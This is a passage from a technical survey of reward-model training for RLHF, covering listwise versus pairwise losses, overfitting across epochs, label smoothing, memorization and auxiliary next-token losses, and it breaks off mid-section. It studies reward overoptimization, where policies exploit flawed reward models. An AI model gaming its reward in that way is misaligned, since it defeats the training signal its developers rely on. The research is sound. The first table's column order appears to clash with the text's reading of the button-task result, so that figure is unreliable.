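Researchers have rarely trained language reward models on the same rankings with both losses. The closest recent test comes from robotics. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank camera images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They trained a reward model on the rankings with either the Plackett–Luce loss or the Bradley–Terry loss on all pairs, and used its scores to train the robot's policy. Each round of training added four rankings. The table shows the policies' success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, with Plackett–Luce first.

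| Images per ranking | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
| 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |
| 2 (single pairs) | 89 | 39 | 38 |

The all-pairs loss has the higher average in six of the nine matched settings, but the runs varied so much that no difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Katkuri and colleagues take the largest gap, 26% against 7% on the button task, as a sign that keeping the full ranking can help, but the correction raised its p-value from 0.045 to 0.405.

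The bottom row is more surprising because four single pairs per round worked about as well as four rankings of five images, which contain 40 pairs. Longer rankings may be harder to get right, or the tasks may not have needed the extra information. Five noisy runs per setting are too few to tell which explanation is right. The runs also weren't perfectly matched, because each collected its own images as its policy learned.

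*RewardAnything* (2025) reports a much larger difference in favor of lists. Converting its listwise training data to pairs reduced accuracy on its own benchmark from 81.9% to about 73%. But RewardAnything is a judge, trained with reinforcement learning, that writes out its reasoning before scoring several responses. It may benefit from seeing all the candidates at once, which a reward head can't do because it scores each response separately under either loss.

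### Mistakes and near-copies

One misplaced response in a ranking can affect many comparisons. Moving a response from last place to first in a list of nine reverses eight of the 36 pairs. Long lists also make mistakes more likely, because people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to rank no more than seven options, a limit that InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded. All the pairs in a ranking also come from one person at one sitting, so a misread prompt or an unusual taste distorts the whole set.

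A misplaced response affects the two losses differently. The table again uses scores of 2, 1 and 0, with A, B, C as the correct order, and shows how strongly each loss pushes the misplaced response's score in the wrong direction.

| Mistake | Plackett–Luce | Summed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| C placed first instead of last | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| A placed last instead of first | 1.55 | 1.61 |

The Plackett–Luce loss penalizes a good response ranked too low more than a bad one ranked too high, while the pairwise loss penalizes both mistakes equally. Under Plackett–Luce, a bad response ranked first leaves the list after one step, so the gradient on its score can't exceed 1 in magnitude. A good response ranked last stays in the list to the end, and every step pushes its score down.

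Near-copies cause a different problem, because the Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the list. If A and B are equally good, each has a one-half chance of being ranked first. Under the model, adding a near-copy of A cuts B's chance to one-third, even though an annotator who prefers B to A will also prefer B to the copy.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) raises a related doubt about the Plackett–Luce model. Under this model, pairs that share no response are statistically independent, so a ranking of three copies of A and three of B would provide three independent comparisons of A with B. The paper considers it unlikely that a person would judge the copies independently. If 73% of people prefer A, the model predicts that all three comparisons will agree only 41% of the time, whereas a consistent annotator would rank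 all the copies of one response above all the copies of the other.

This consistency makes the Plackett–Luce loss overestimate the reward difference between A and B. If 73% of annotators rank all three copies of A first and the rest rank all three copies of B first, the loss is lowest at Δ ≈ 1.32, which corresponds to a 79% preference for A. The pairwise loss is still lowest at the correct value, Δ = 1.00, because it depends only on how often A beats B. However, it counts each annotator's single opinion nine times, which gives that prompt's A–B comparison too much influence. Responses sampled from one model often differ by only a few words, so removing near-duplicates before annotation is worthwhile with either loss.

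## Why do reward models overfit so fast, and is one epoch the right limit?

Putting all the pairs from a ranking in the same batch keeps a reward model from training on the same response in several separate updates during one epoch. A second epoch still repeats every response, and many developers have found that even one repetition causes overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted quickly when trained for more than one epoch, and its validation loss became clearly worse. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

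Most developers since then have also stopped after one epoch. Malik and colleagues list Llama 2 among the projects that did so, and Lambert still describes one epoch as the most common practice. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) is typical of recent work and uses one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The strongest warning comes from *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere. Cohere's reward models suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch, so the company trained in two stages on different data instead. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, and the second about 350,000 better ones at less than a tenth of the peak learning rate.

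The one-epoch convention also limits the evidence, because studies that follow it don't show whether a second epoch would have helped. *RLBFF* (2025), for example, trained its Bradley–Terry model for one epoch because such models are known to overfit, then did the same for its other scalar reward models to keep the comparison fair.

### Rising loss and falling accuracy

Held-out loss can rise even if the model still ranks every pair the same way. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the gap between the two scores is the same in every pair.

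| Size of the score difference | Accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.624 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.727 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.949 |

The loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. At a gap of 2, it is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every response the same score. Training on separable data keeps inflating the scores, so we should expect some rise in held-out loss even without any forgetting. If only the scale of the scores changed, best-of-n sampling would pick the same responses in all four rows.

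Falling accuracy is more serious than rising loss because it means the model ranks responses less well. The evidence is mixed on whether extra epochs cause it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes responses longer, trained some reward models for five epochs and saw no significant drop in held-out accuracy. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that both loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. The InstructGPT paper mentions only the loss, so it doesn't establish that a second epoch would have made the rankings worse.

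Loss can also be a poor guide to usefulness in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that accuracy on reasoning benchmarks kept rising over repeated epochs on long worked solutions, even though the validation metrics looked like overfitting. The paper suggests this happens because repetition brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. Reward models may not behave the same way, because each preference label contains far less information than a worked solution.

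### One comparison against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the overfitting to uneven coverage in the data. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third.

Suppose the first of three responses has a true reward 1 higher than each of the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it should beat either of them 73% of the time. If it is compared with the second response a thousand times, the fitted difference between their rewards will be close to 1. If it is compared with the third response only once, the third response will win, despite its lower reward, with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. Whichever response wins that single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the fitted difference in the winner's favor grows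 toward infinity.

In about one case in four, full training scores the third response infinitely far above the best one. This error causes both overfitting, because the held-out loss has no upper limit, and overoptimization, because a policy optimized against the scores settles on a response worth 0 instead of 1.

Stopping after a single gradient step avoids this. If all scores start equal, every comparison has the same gradient, so each win raises a response's score by a fixed amount and each loss lowers it by the same amount. After one step over the whole dataset, a response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The table shows a typical outcome when the single comparison came out wrong. Full training determines only the differences between scores, so the last column sets the first response's score to 0.

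| Response | True score | Wins minus losses | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 731 − 270 = 461 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 269 − 731 = −462 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | +∞ |

The first response has the highest score after one step, even though it lost to the third. The score of a response with only one comparison can't change much, so this rule favors responses that have won many comparisons.

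The rule is crude, though. One step gives the second and third responses very different scores, even though they are equally good. A response that won 550 of 1,000 comparisons would score 100, while one that won all ten of its comparisons would score only 10. One epoch also takes many steps. InstructGPT's reward model took about 500, with 33,000 prompts in batches of 64.

Real preference data also differs from the example, because most responses appear in only a few comparisons. The closest equivalent is probably in how often features appear across responses. Thousands of pairs contain evidence on whether people like answers that follow the instructions, but perhaps only one contains a particular odd phrase. The model would mostly learn the common features early in training and fit the odd phrases in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues did not prove this, since their theorems cover a table of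 separate scores and not a network.

### Softening the labels during training

Their proposed method, Iterative Data Smoothing, trains for several epochs but changes the labels along the way. Each pair has a soft label y, which starts at 1 for the recorded winner. Every epoch makes two updates:

1. The model trains on the current labels, using the usual soft-label loss with y as the target.
2. Each label moves toward the model's prediction: y becomes (1 − β)y + βσ(Δ).

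The language-model experiments used β = 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label becomes 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. If the model gives it only 0.2, the label becomes 0.44 and no longer favors the recorded winner.

The method relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When the data contains many comparisons of the same two responses, their scores change faster than the label softens, so the prediction gets close to the true preference rate. With only one or two comparisons, the label drops toward one half before the scores have moved far, and Δ stays near zero.

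Zhu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, drew new labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models began to overfit after one or two epochs of plain training. With Iterative Data Smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it leveled off. Larger models gained more after the first epoch, possibly because their predictions made better labels.

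The researchers then trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. For each method they used the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the plain reward model also benefited from early stopping. The policy trained with it still overoptimized within a few thousand steps, whereas the gold score kept rising for the policy trained with the smoothed reward model. On Reddit summaries, plain training hardly reduced accuracy and the two reward models differed little in loss, but the gap between the policies was large.

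One reason for caution is that the only noise in the labels was the random noise that the theory assumes. If human annotators made the same mistake on many similar pairs, the model would learn that mistake in the first epoch, and the label updates would then reinforce it.

The researchers also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. Restoring checkpoints prevents a lasting rise in loss with any training method, so it may explain some of the steady decline.

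The other problem is that training to convergence doesn't reliably recover the true score differences. Zhu and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of the method in which all comparisons of the same two responses share one soft label. When the votes are mixed, this version stops changing only at Δ = 0 with a label of one half, so training for long enough would erase every preference, and the scores are useful only before that point. In the algorithm as printed, each comparison has its own label, and training can settle wherever labels and predictions agree. The result still depends on the two step sizes and the stopping time as well as on the data. A variant that can settle at the true score differences did worse in preliminary experiments and also overfitted.

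### Other possible causes

Apart from uneven coverage, reward models may also overfit quickly because they have very few labels for their size. A preference label contains at most one bit of information, whereas a response used for supervised fine-tuning gives the model something to predict at every token. Verhoeven and colleagues trained only 2% of their 1-billion-parameter model on PRISM, a dataset of 57,900 preference pairs, but those 22.5 million parameters still amounted to nearly 400 per label.

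Size alone doesn't make a reward model worse, however. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for held-out accuracy on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Larger models were more accurate on the same data, but increasing the dataset by a given percentage helped about twice as much as increasing the number of parameters by the same percentage. The pattern was less regular on summarization data.

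Label noise may also contribute to overfitting, since a model that fits a wrong label learns something false. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports only minor variation in validation loss for reward models trained for five epochs on labels without added noise. This is consistent with noise contributing to overfitting, but the models had only 44 million parameters and may have been too small to memorize much.

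Repeated text is harder to rule out. Verhoeven and colleagues also used a dataset called Community Alignment, in which users picked the best of four responses. Each choice gives three pairs with the same chosen response, so one epoch trains the network on that response three times unless the training code groups the pairs. Both datasets also contain multi-turn conversations, whose openings reappear in the prompt for each later turn. One epoch can therefore repeat much more text in one dataset than in another.

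### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset to find out which pairs the models memorized. Each pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. They measured memorization as the difference between the two groups in the average probability given to the recorded choice. They deliberately trained the models for three epochs, longer than was best.

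Some of the examples the models memorized were exceptions to simple rules. The models had learned that people prefer long, compliant responses, and applied this to unseen pairs. When an annotator had chosen a very short answer or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn common features first and individual exceptions later.

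More surprisingly, the more strongly a user preferred one response, the higher the probability the models gave to the recorded choice after training on it, but the strength of the preference made little difference on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model should use general rules to get the obvious cases right and memorize only the difficult ones.

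For PRISM, the training loss may explain part of this pattern. It used the stated strength of preference, so it may have pushed the scores furthest apart on these pairs. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength. The researchers also held out whole users rather than single pairs, so some of the measured memorization could be the model learning particular users' tastes.

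### When a second epoch helped

Malik and colleagues ran the most useful test of the one-epoch rule, training 120 reward models while building RewardBench 2. They varied the number of epochs and the learning rate on the Tulu mix (270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o) and the Skywork mix (80,000 curated pairs). The table shows average RewardBench 2 scores.

| Starting model | Data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
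|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A third epoch never beat the second. A second epoch on the Tulu data raised the Tulu-based model's score by about 3 points at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest rate every additional epoch lowered it by about 3 points. The other two gains are small, and two models with the same listed settings elsewhere in the paper scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a difference of about a point could be chance.

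Learning rate and epochs partly substitute for each other. Three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶, which have the same product of learning rate and epochs, both scored 60.0. Some of the benefit of a second epoch may therefore come from moving the weights further, which a higher learning rate could also do. The best setting for the Tulu data was two epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶, but nobody ran one epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ for comparison, so the table can't show whether repeating the data itself helped.

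Malik and colleagues also picked the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data. After the initial sweep they tried only one and two epochs, and eight of the 18 best models had trained for two, so the split was nearly even.

For the Qwen-based model, a second epoch raised the score on the ties section from 47.5 to 62.4 but barely changed the average, because scores on other sections fell.

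The same researchers used some of the reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. The table pairs models that differ only in the number of epochs. The last two columns are average scores on language-model benchmarks, where the policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Starting model, data and learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL, both datasets, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
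| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |

Best-of-16 scores moved in the same direction as RewardBench 2 scores. PPO scores were slightly lower with more epochs in all four rows, even where the reward model had improved by almost 4 points. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Malik and colleagues conclude that training for several epochs does not inherently hurt the policy. But they report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so the table wouldn't show whether a reward model led to faster overoptimization later in the run.

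### The learning-rate schedule

Epoch counts are also hard to compare because many training programs lower the learning rate steadily to zero over the whole run. After one epoch, the rate is zero in a one-epoch run but still half its peak in a two-epoch run, so the midpoint of the two-epoch run is not the model that a one-epoch run would have produced. A validation curve from a single long run can make one epoch look worse than it is, because the model at that point has not had the small final steps. Doubling the number of epochs at the same peak rate also doubles the total amount of training.

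*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used one epoch, linear learning-rate decay and batches of 256 pairs in early experiments. The final models used a constant learning rate and batches of 10,240. Final performance didn't change, and the larger batches cut training compute by about 35%. This suggests that the learning-rate schedule isn't critical, but its effect is hard to isolate because the batch size changed too.

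Developers with enough data have less reason to repeat any of it. The final Skywork models were trained on 26 million curated pairs. *WorldPM* (2025), a large-scale study of preference modeling, used 1,536 steps with batches of about 10,000, or roughly 15 million comparisons. But new data is more useful than a second epoch only if it is good. In the Skywork experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small initial dataset did not produce a better reward model.

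### Early stopping and other regularizers

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This avoids having to choose the number of epochs in advance. *A Long Way to Go* trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. *RLBFF* saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so the best model could come from partway through the only epoch.

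Loss often favors an earlier checkpoint than accuracy does, and neither reliably predicts how a policy will turn out. Validation loss did not predict which of the 44-million-parameter models resisted overoptimization. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer questions and found that the best policies came from reward models with moderate accuracy and a moderate number of training steps. This suggests stopping before accuracy peaks, at least in that setting.

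Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which in principle stops scores from growing without limit, but it may do very little during fine-tuning. *WorldPM* used a coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ but doesn't report a comparison without weight decay. In the usual form, each step multiplies the weights by 1 minus the product of the coefficient and the learning rate, which shrinks them by about 0.05% over 1,536 steps. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is another standard remedy for overfitting, but direct tests of it on reward models are hard to find.

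There is more evidence on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Verhoeven and colleagues review several studies of language models and conclude that models trained with LoRA or similar methods memorize less of their training data than fully fine-tuned models that perform equally well. They trained their own reward models with LoRA, and validation loss and accuracy were still best after one epoch. LoRA may have slowed the overfitting, but they didn't train a fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

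## Do auxiliary losses on the shared network improve generalization?

LoRA limits how much training can change the pretrained network. An auxiliary loss instead gives the network a second task during reward training, which it can do well only if its hidden states keep useful information. The usual task is next-token prediction, which the network already learned in pretraining.

Training a new reward head may damage the shared network. The head's weights usually start out random, so the first updates push the hidden states in a meaningless direction. These updates are also large, because the model can't yet tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

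Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, comparing fine-tuning the whole network with training only the head. Across ten datasets, average accuracy on familiar kinds of images was 85% with fine-tuning and 83% with head-only training. On unfamiliar kinds, it was 59% with fine-tuning and 66% with head-only training.

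Large early gradients only partly explain why fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. For a two-layer linear network, Kumar and colleagues proved that the distortion occurs even with a vanishingly small learning rate and a head that starts at zero. For example, suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂, so the ideal head is v = 1. If x₂ is zero in every training example, gradient descent changes v and b₁ together but never changes b₂.

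| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Final weight on x₁ | Final weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the one whose head started at the right value handles x₂ correctly. This suggests training the head alone first and then the whole network. In the image experiments, that order beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones.

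There is less evidence from reward models. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained 2-billion-parameter models on 8,000 preference pairs. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a model with a frozen network scored 68.8% and one with a trainable network scored 65.1%. The test has only about 200 comparisons, so the gap amounts to seven or eight of them. The two models tied on MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot answers. With 40,000 training pairs or more, the trainable network did better on both tests.

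### The early next-token loss

Developers used a next-token loss before this theory appeared. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers (outcome reward models, in Lambert's terms) to estimate whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. For each problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a fine-tuned language model and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They called adding a next-token loss to the verifier's training "a strict improvement".

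"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that verifiers worked better when they scored the solution after every token rather than once at the end. The verifier that scored only once learned faster at first but soon overfitted, perhaps because it was memorizing final answers. Dropout significantly improved the verifiers, though this doesn't show that it would help with a pairwise loss.

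Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the next-token loss on preference pairs. They first trained on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned on much smaller target datasets. In the first stage they compared four options:

- Skipping the stage was the baseline.
- The preference loss alone helped when the target dataset was very small, but fell behind the baseline as the target dataset grew.
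- The next-token loss on the better response did about as well as the baseline.
- The sum of the two losses consistently reduced the amount of target data needed.

Askell and colleagues suspected that the preference loss alone teaches trivial features such as length and word frequency. But all four versions in the experiment combined the preference and next-token losses in the second stage, which is the closest to ordinary reward-model training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the next-token loss helps there.

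*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) still included a weighted next-token loss on the preferred response. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents a training framework, describes the classic recipe without this loss. Nikulkov's *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) describes the standard recipe as the Bradley–Terry loss alone. One reason the extra loss fell out of use may be that keeping a second output layer takes more memory and code.

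### How GRM works

Yang and colleagues revived the idea in 2024 with the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). GRM keeps the original language-model head beside the reward head, and both read the same hidden states. The total loss is

(1 − α)L_reward + αL_reg

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and L_reg is a text-generation loss. Write π(y) for the probability that the language-model head gives to response y, π_ref(y) for the probability under the original model, and y_c and y_r for the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers tested three versions of L_reg:

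- DPO: −log σ(β log[π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log π(y_c) − β log π(y_r))
- SFT (supervised fine-tuning): −log σ(β log π(y_c))

They set β to 0.1. The weight α was 0.01 with GRM's default two-layer reward head and 0.001 with a linear head.

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimizes −log π(y_c), without the logistic function. For most responses, the GRM loss is almost exactly β times this usual loss. For example, if β = 0.1 and a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, the usual loss is 100 and the GRM loss is 10.00005. The logistic function matters only for short or very predictable responses, where it weakens the gradient by up to half.

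With the default settings, the SFT term is therefore close to an ordinary next-token loss weighted by αβ = 0.001. This is consistent with a separate test in which Yang and colleagues used the plain log-likelihood. With α = 0.001 and 400,000 pairs, that version scored 80.2% on HHH-Alignment, about the same as GRM's 79.8%. With α = 0.005, it scored 77.6%. The auxiliary loss is small, since the 100-token response adds only about 0.1 to a reward loss that starts near 0.69.

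### Does the theory justify the method?

Yang and colleagues derive their losses from a contest between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it. The reward model minimizes

L_reward + γ max over π of J(π)

where J(π) is the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy has a known formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into J gives β log Z, a kind of soft maximum of the scores of all the responses the reference model might write. Minimizing β log Z would discourage high scores for responses outside the training data, which is a sensible defense against overoptimization.

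Z is a sum over all possible responses, so computing it exactly is infeasible. The derivation avoids this by assuming that the chosen responses have an average score of zero. The penalty then equals −β times the average of log[π*(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)]. Since π_ref is fixed, minimizing this is the same as supervised fine-tuning of π* on the chosen responses. The DPO term is a fraction α of the reward loss with its scores rewritten in terms of π*, so within the derivation it adds no regularization.

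The last step of GRM's derivation replaces π*, which the scores fully determine, with a separate language-model head. Raising that head's probability for a chosen response doesn't directly lower the score of any other response. The head can affect scores only through the shared network, so the derivation doesn't show that GRM resists an adversarial policy.

Two further experiments help explain why GRM works. In one, Yang and colleagues dropped the language-model head and added a term that raises the scores of chosen responses. Trained on 40,000 pairs, this version scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for plain training and 78.7% for GRM. But it omits log Z, which would hold down other scores, so the result is weak evidence about the full objective.

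The other experiment applied the next-token loss to generic text from the web, scientific papers and books. With 400,000 pairs, the resulting model scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, nearly matching GRM. With 40,000, it scored 74.5%, below GRM but above plain training. The adversarial derivation does not explain why unrelated text would help, so this result favors the simpler explanation that the loss preserves pretrained features.

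### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The researchers trained most of their models with LoRA for two epochs on the Unified-Feedback dataset. The table shows percent accuracy for Gemma 2B models, with results for 400,000 training pairs listed first and 40,000 second. Unified-Feedback accuracy is measured on held-out pairs from that dataset, and the other two tests are out-of-distribution.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
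|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 / 69.6 | 75.0 / 69.8 | 72.6 / 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 68.5 | 72.1 / 68.8 | 71.2 / 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| GRM, DPO | 73.8 / 70.2 | 79.2 / 71.6 | 73.4 / 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 / 71.4 | 79.7 / 76.6 | 73.0 / 72.1 |
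| GRM, SFT | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the SFT version improved on plain training by 1.1 points on familiar data and by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. The HHH-Alignment gain amounts to about 13 more comparisons judged correctly. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs also beat plain training on 400,000 pairs on both out-of-distribution tests, which is stronger evidence that it generalizes better.

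RewardBench is a larger test. The next table shows average accuracy there for Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B models, again with 400,000 pairs first.

| Method | 2B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 68.2 / 64.5 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Margin | 70.2 / 66.1 | 74.5 / 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 / 61.1 | 76.3 / 72.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 / 65.2 | 76.6 / 69.3 |
| GRM, linear head, DPO without reference | 70.2 / 61.7 | 78.3 / 77.8 |
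| GRM, linear head, SFT | 71.5 / 69.5 | 79.5 / 78.3 |
| GRM, two-layer head, DPO without reference | 70.2 / 66.6 | 78.0 / 78.6 |
| GRM, two-layer head, SFT | 70.8 / 66.8 | 77.6 / 78.4 |

The baselines all have linear heads, so the linear versions of GRM are the fairest comparison. The linear version with the SFT loss beat every baseline in all four settings. Its largest gain was 10.1 points, for the 7B model with 40,000 pairs.

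More than half of that gain came from the Reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But Reasoning scores in this setting varied widely even without GRM. The margin model scored 43.6%, worse than chance, while the label-smoothing model scored 79.7%. Swings this large suggest that some shared feature, such as formatting, determined the results for many of the pairs. The tables give one number per setting without error ranges.

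The printed formula for the label-smoothing baseline probably contains a misprint. It uses the same Δ in both terms, which would make the loss 0.8 times the plain loss. If the code contained the same mistake, the 3.9-point difference between label smoothing and plain training at 7B would be mostly noise.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned every parameter of Llama 3 8B on a public collection of about 700,000 pairs. The resulting model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for a plain reward model that another team trained from the same starting point on the same data. Other differences between the two teams' training could account for part of that gap.

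### Better policies, according to a gold model

To test the effect on policies, the researchers trained new reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They used these reward models for best-of-n sampling, choosing from up to 405 responses per prompt. The gold score of the responses GRM chose kept rising, while the scores for some baselines leveled off or declined. With 7B reward models, the average gold score reached about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for plain training.

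The results differed more under PPO. With the baseline reward models, gold scores began to fall early in training while the reward models' own scores kept rising. With GRM, both rose together. GPT-4o compared final responses from the GRM policy and the plain reward model's policy on 100 prompts. The GRM policy won 68% of comparisons and lost 27% with 2B reward models, and won 73% and lost 21% with 7B ones. The rest were ties. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they optimized against the reward models harder than most developers would.

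GRM kept its advantage when the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the training labels. Its gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards, while most baselines showed more severe overoptimization than before.

Label smoothing did badly in the same kind of test. The gold score fell quickly under both best-of-n and PPO, even though label smoothing had raised the 7B model's RewardBench score in the 40,000-pair experiment.

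The gold model may favor GRM, however, because it was fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, the same model the 7B reward models started from. A method that preserves Mistral's features could agree with the gold model more often without being closer to human judgment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random label flips may not resemble human errors and that they tested no model above 10 billion parameters.

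### Results from other researchers

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, applied GRM's idea to reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters by adding a next-token loss on the preference data. Over four repetitions, accuracy on the test set was about the same as for standard reward models. This is consistent with the GRM results, whose gains were also small on familiar data, but it doesn't confirm the larger gains on unfamiliar data.

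The next-token loss also did not prevent overoptimization. When Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO against these reward models, the gold score fell while the reward model's score rose. They didn't run PPO against a standard reward model, so the loss may have delayed the decline.

Their solution was to use the language-model head during reinforcement learning to penalize tokens to which it assigns essentially no probability, since a response containing such a token is probably unlike the preference data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving responses without such tokens, but on only 58.1% of those involving responses with them. The head can therefore help identify responses on which the reward model is less reliable, even if training the head doesn't improve the scores.

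A small next-token loss also made the role-playing reward models of Fang and colleagues more accurate, which provides some support from a different task. These results make a small next-token loss worth trying when preference data is scarce or the reward model will score unfamiliar text. The case is weaker for large models trained on millions of preference pairs.

### Removing information instead of preserving it

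Other additions to the training objective include regression on ratings and penalties on the length of the hidden-state vectors. An information bottleneck does nearly the opposite of a next-token loss, because it removes information that the score doesn't need. Miao and colleagues applied it to reward models in 2024 with a method called InfoRM.

In a standard information bottleneck, the network converts the hidden state into a small set of latent variables. For each one it outputs a mean μ and a spread s, draws a random value from the normal distribution they define, and passes the value to the reward head. The loss adds the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which for each variable is

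½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

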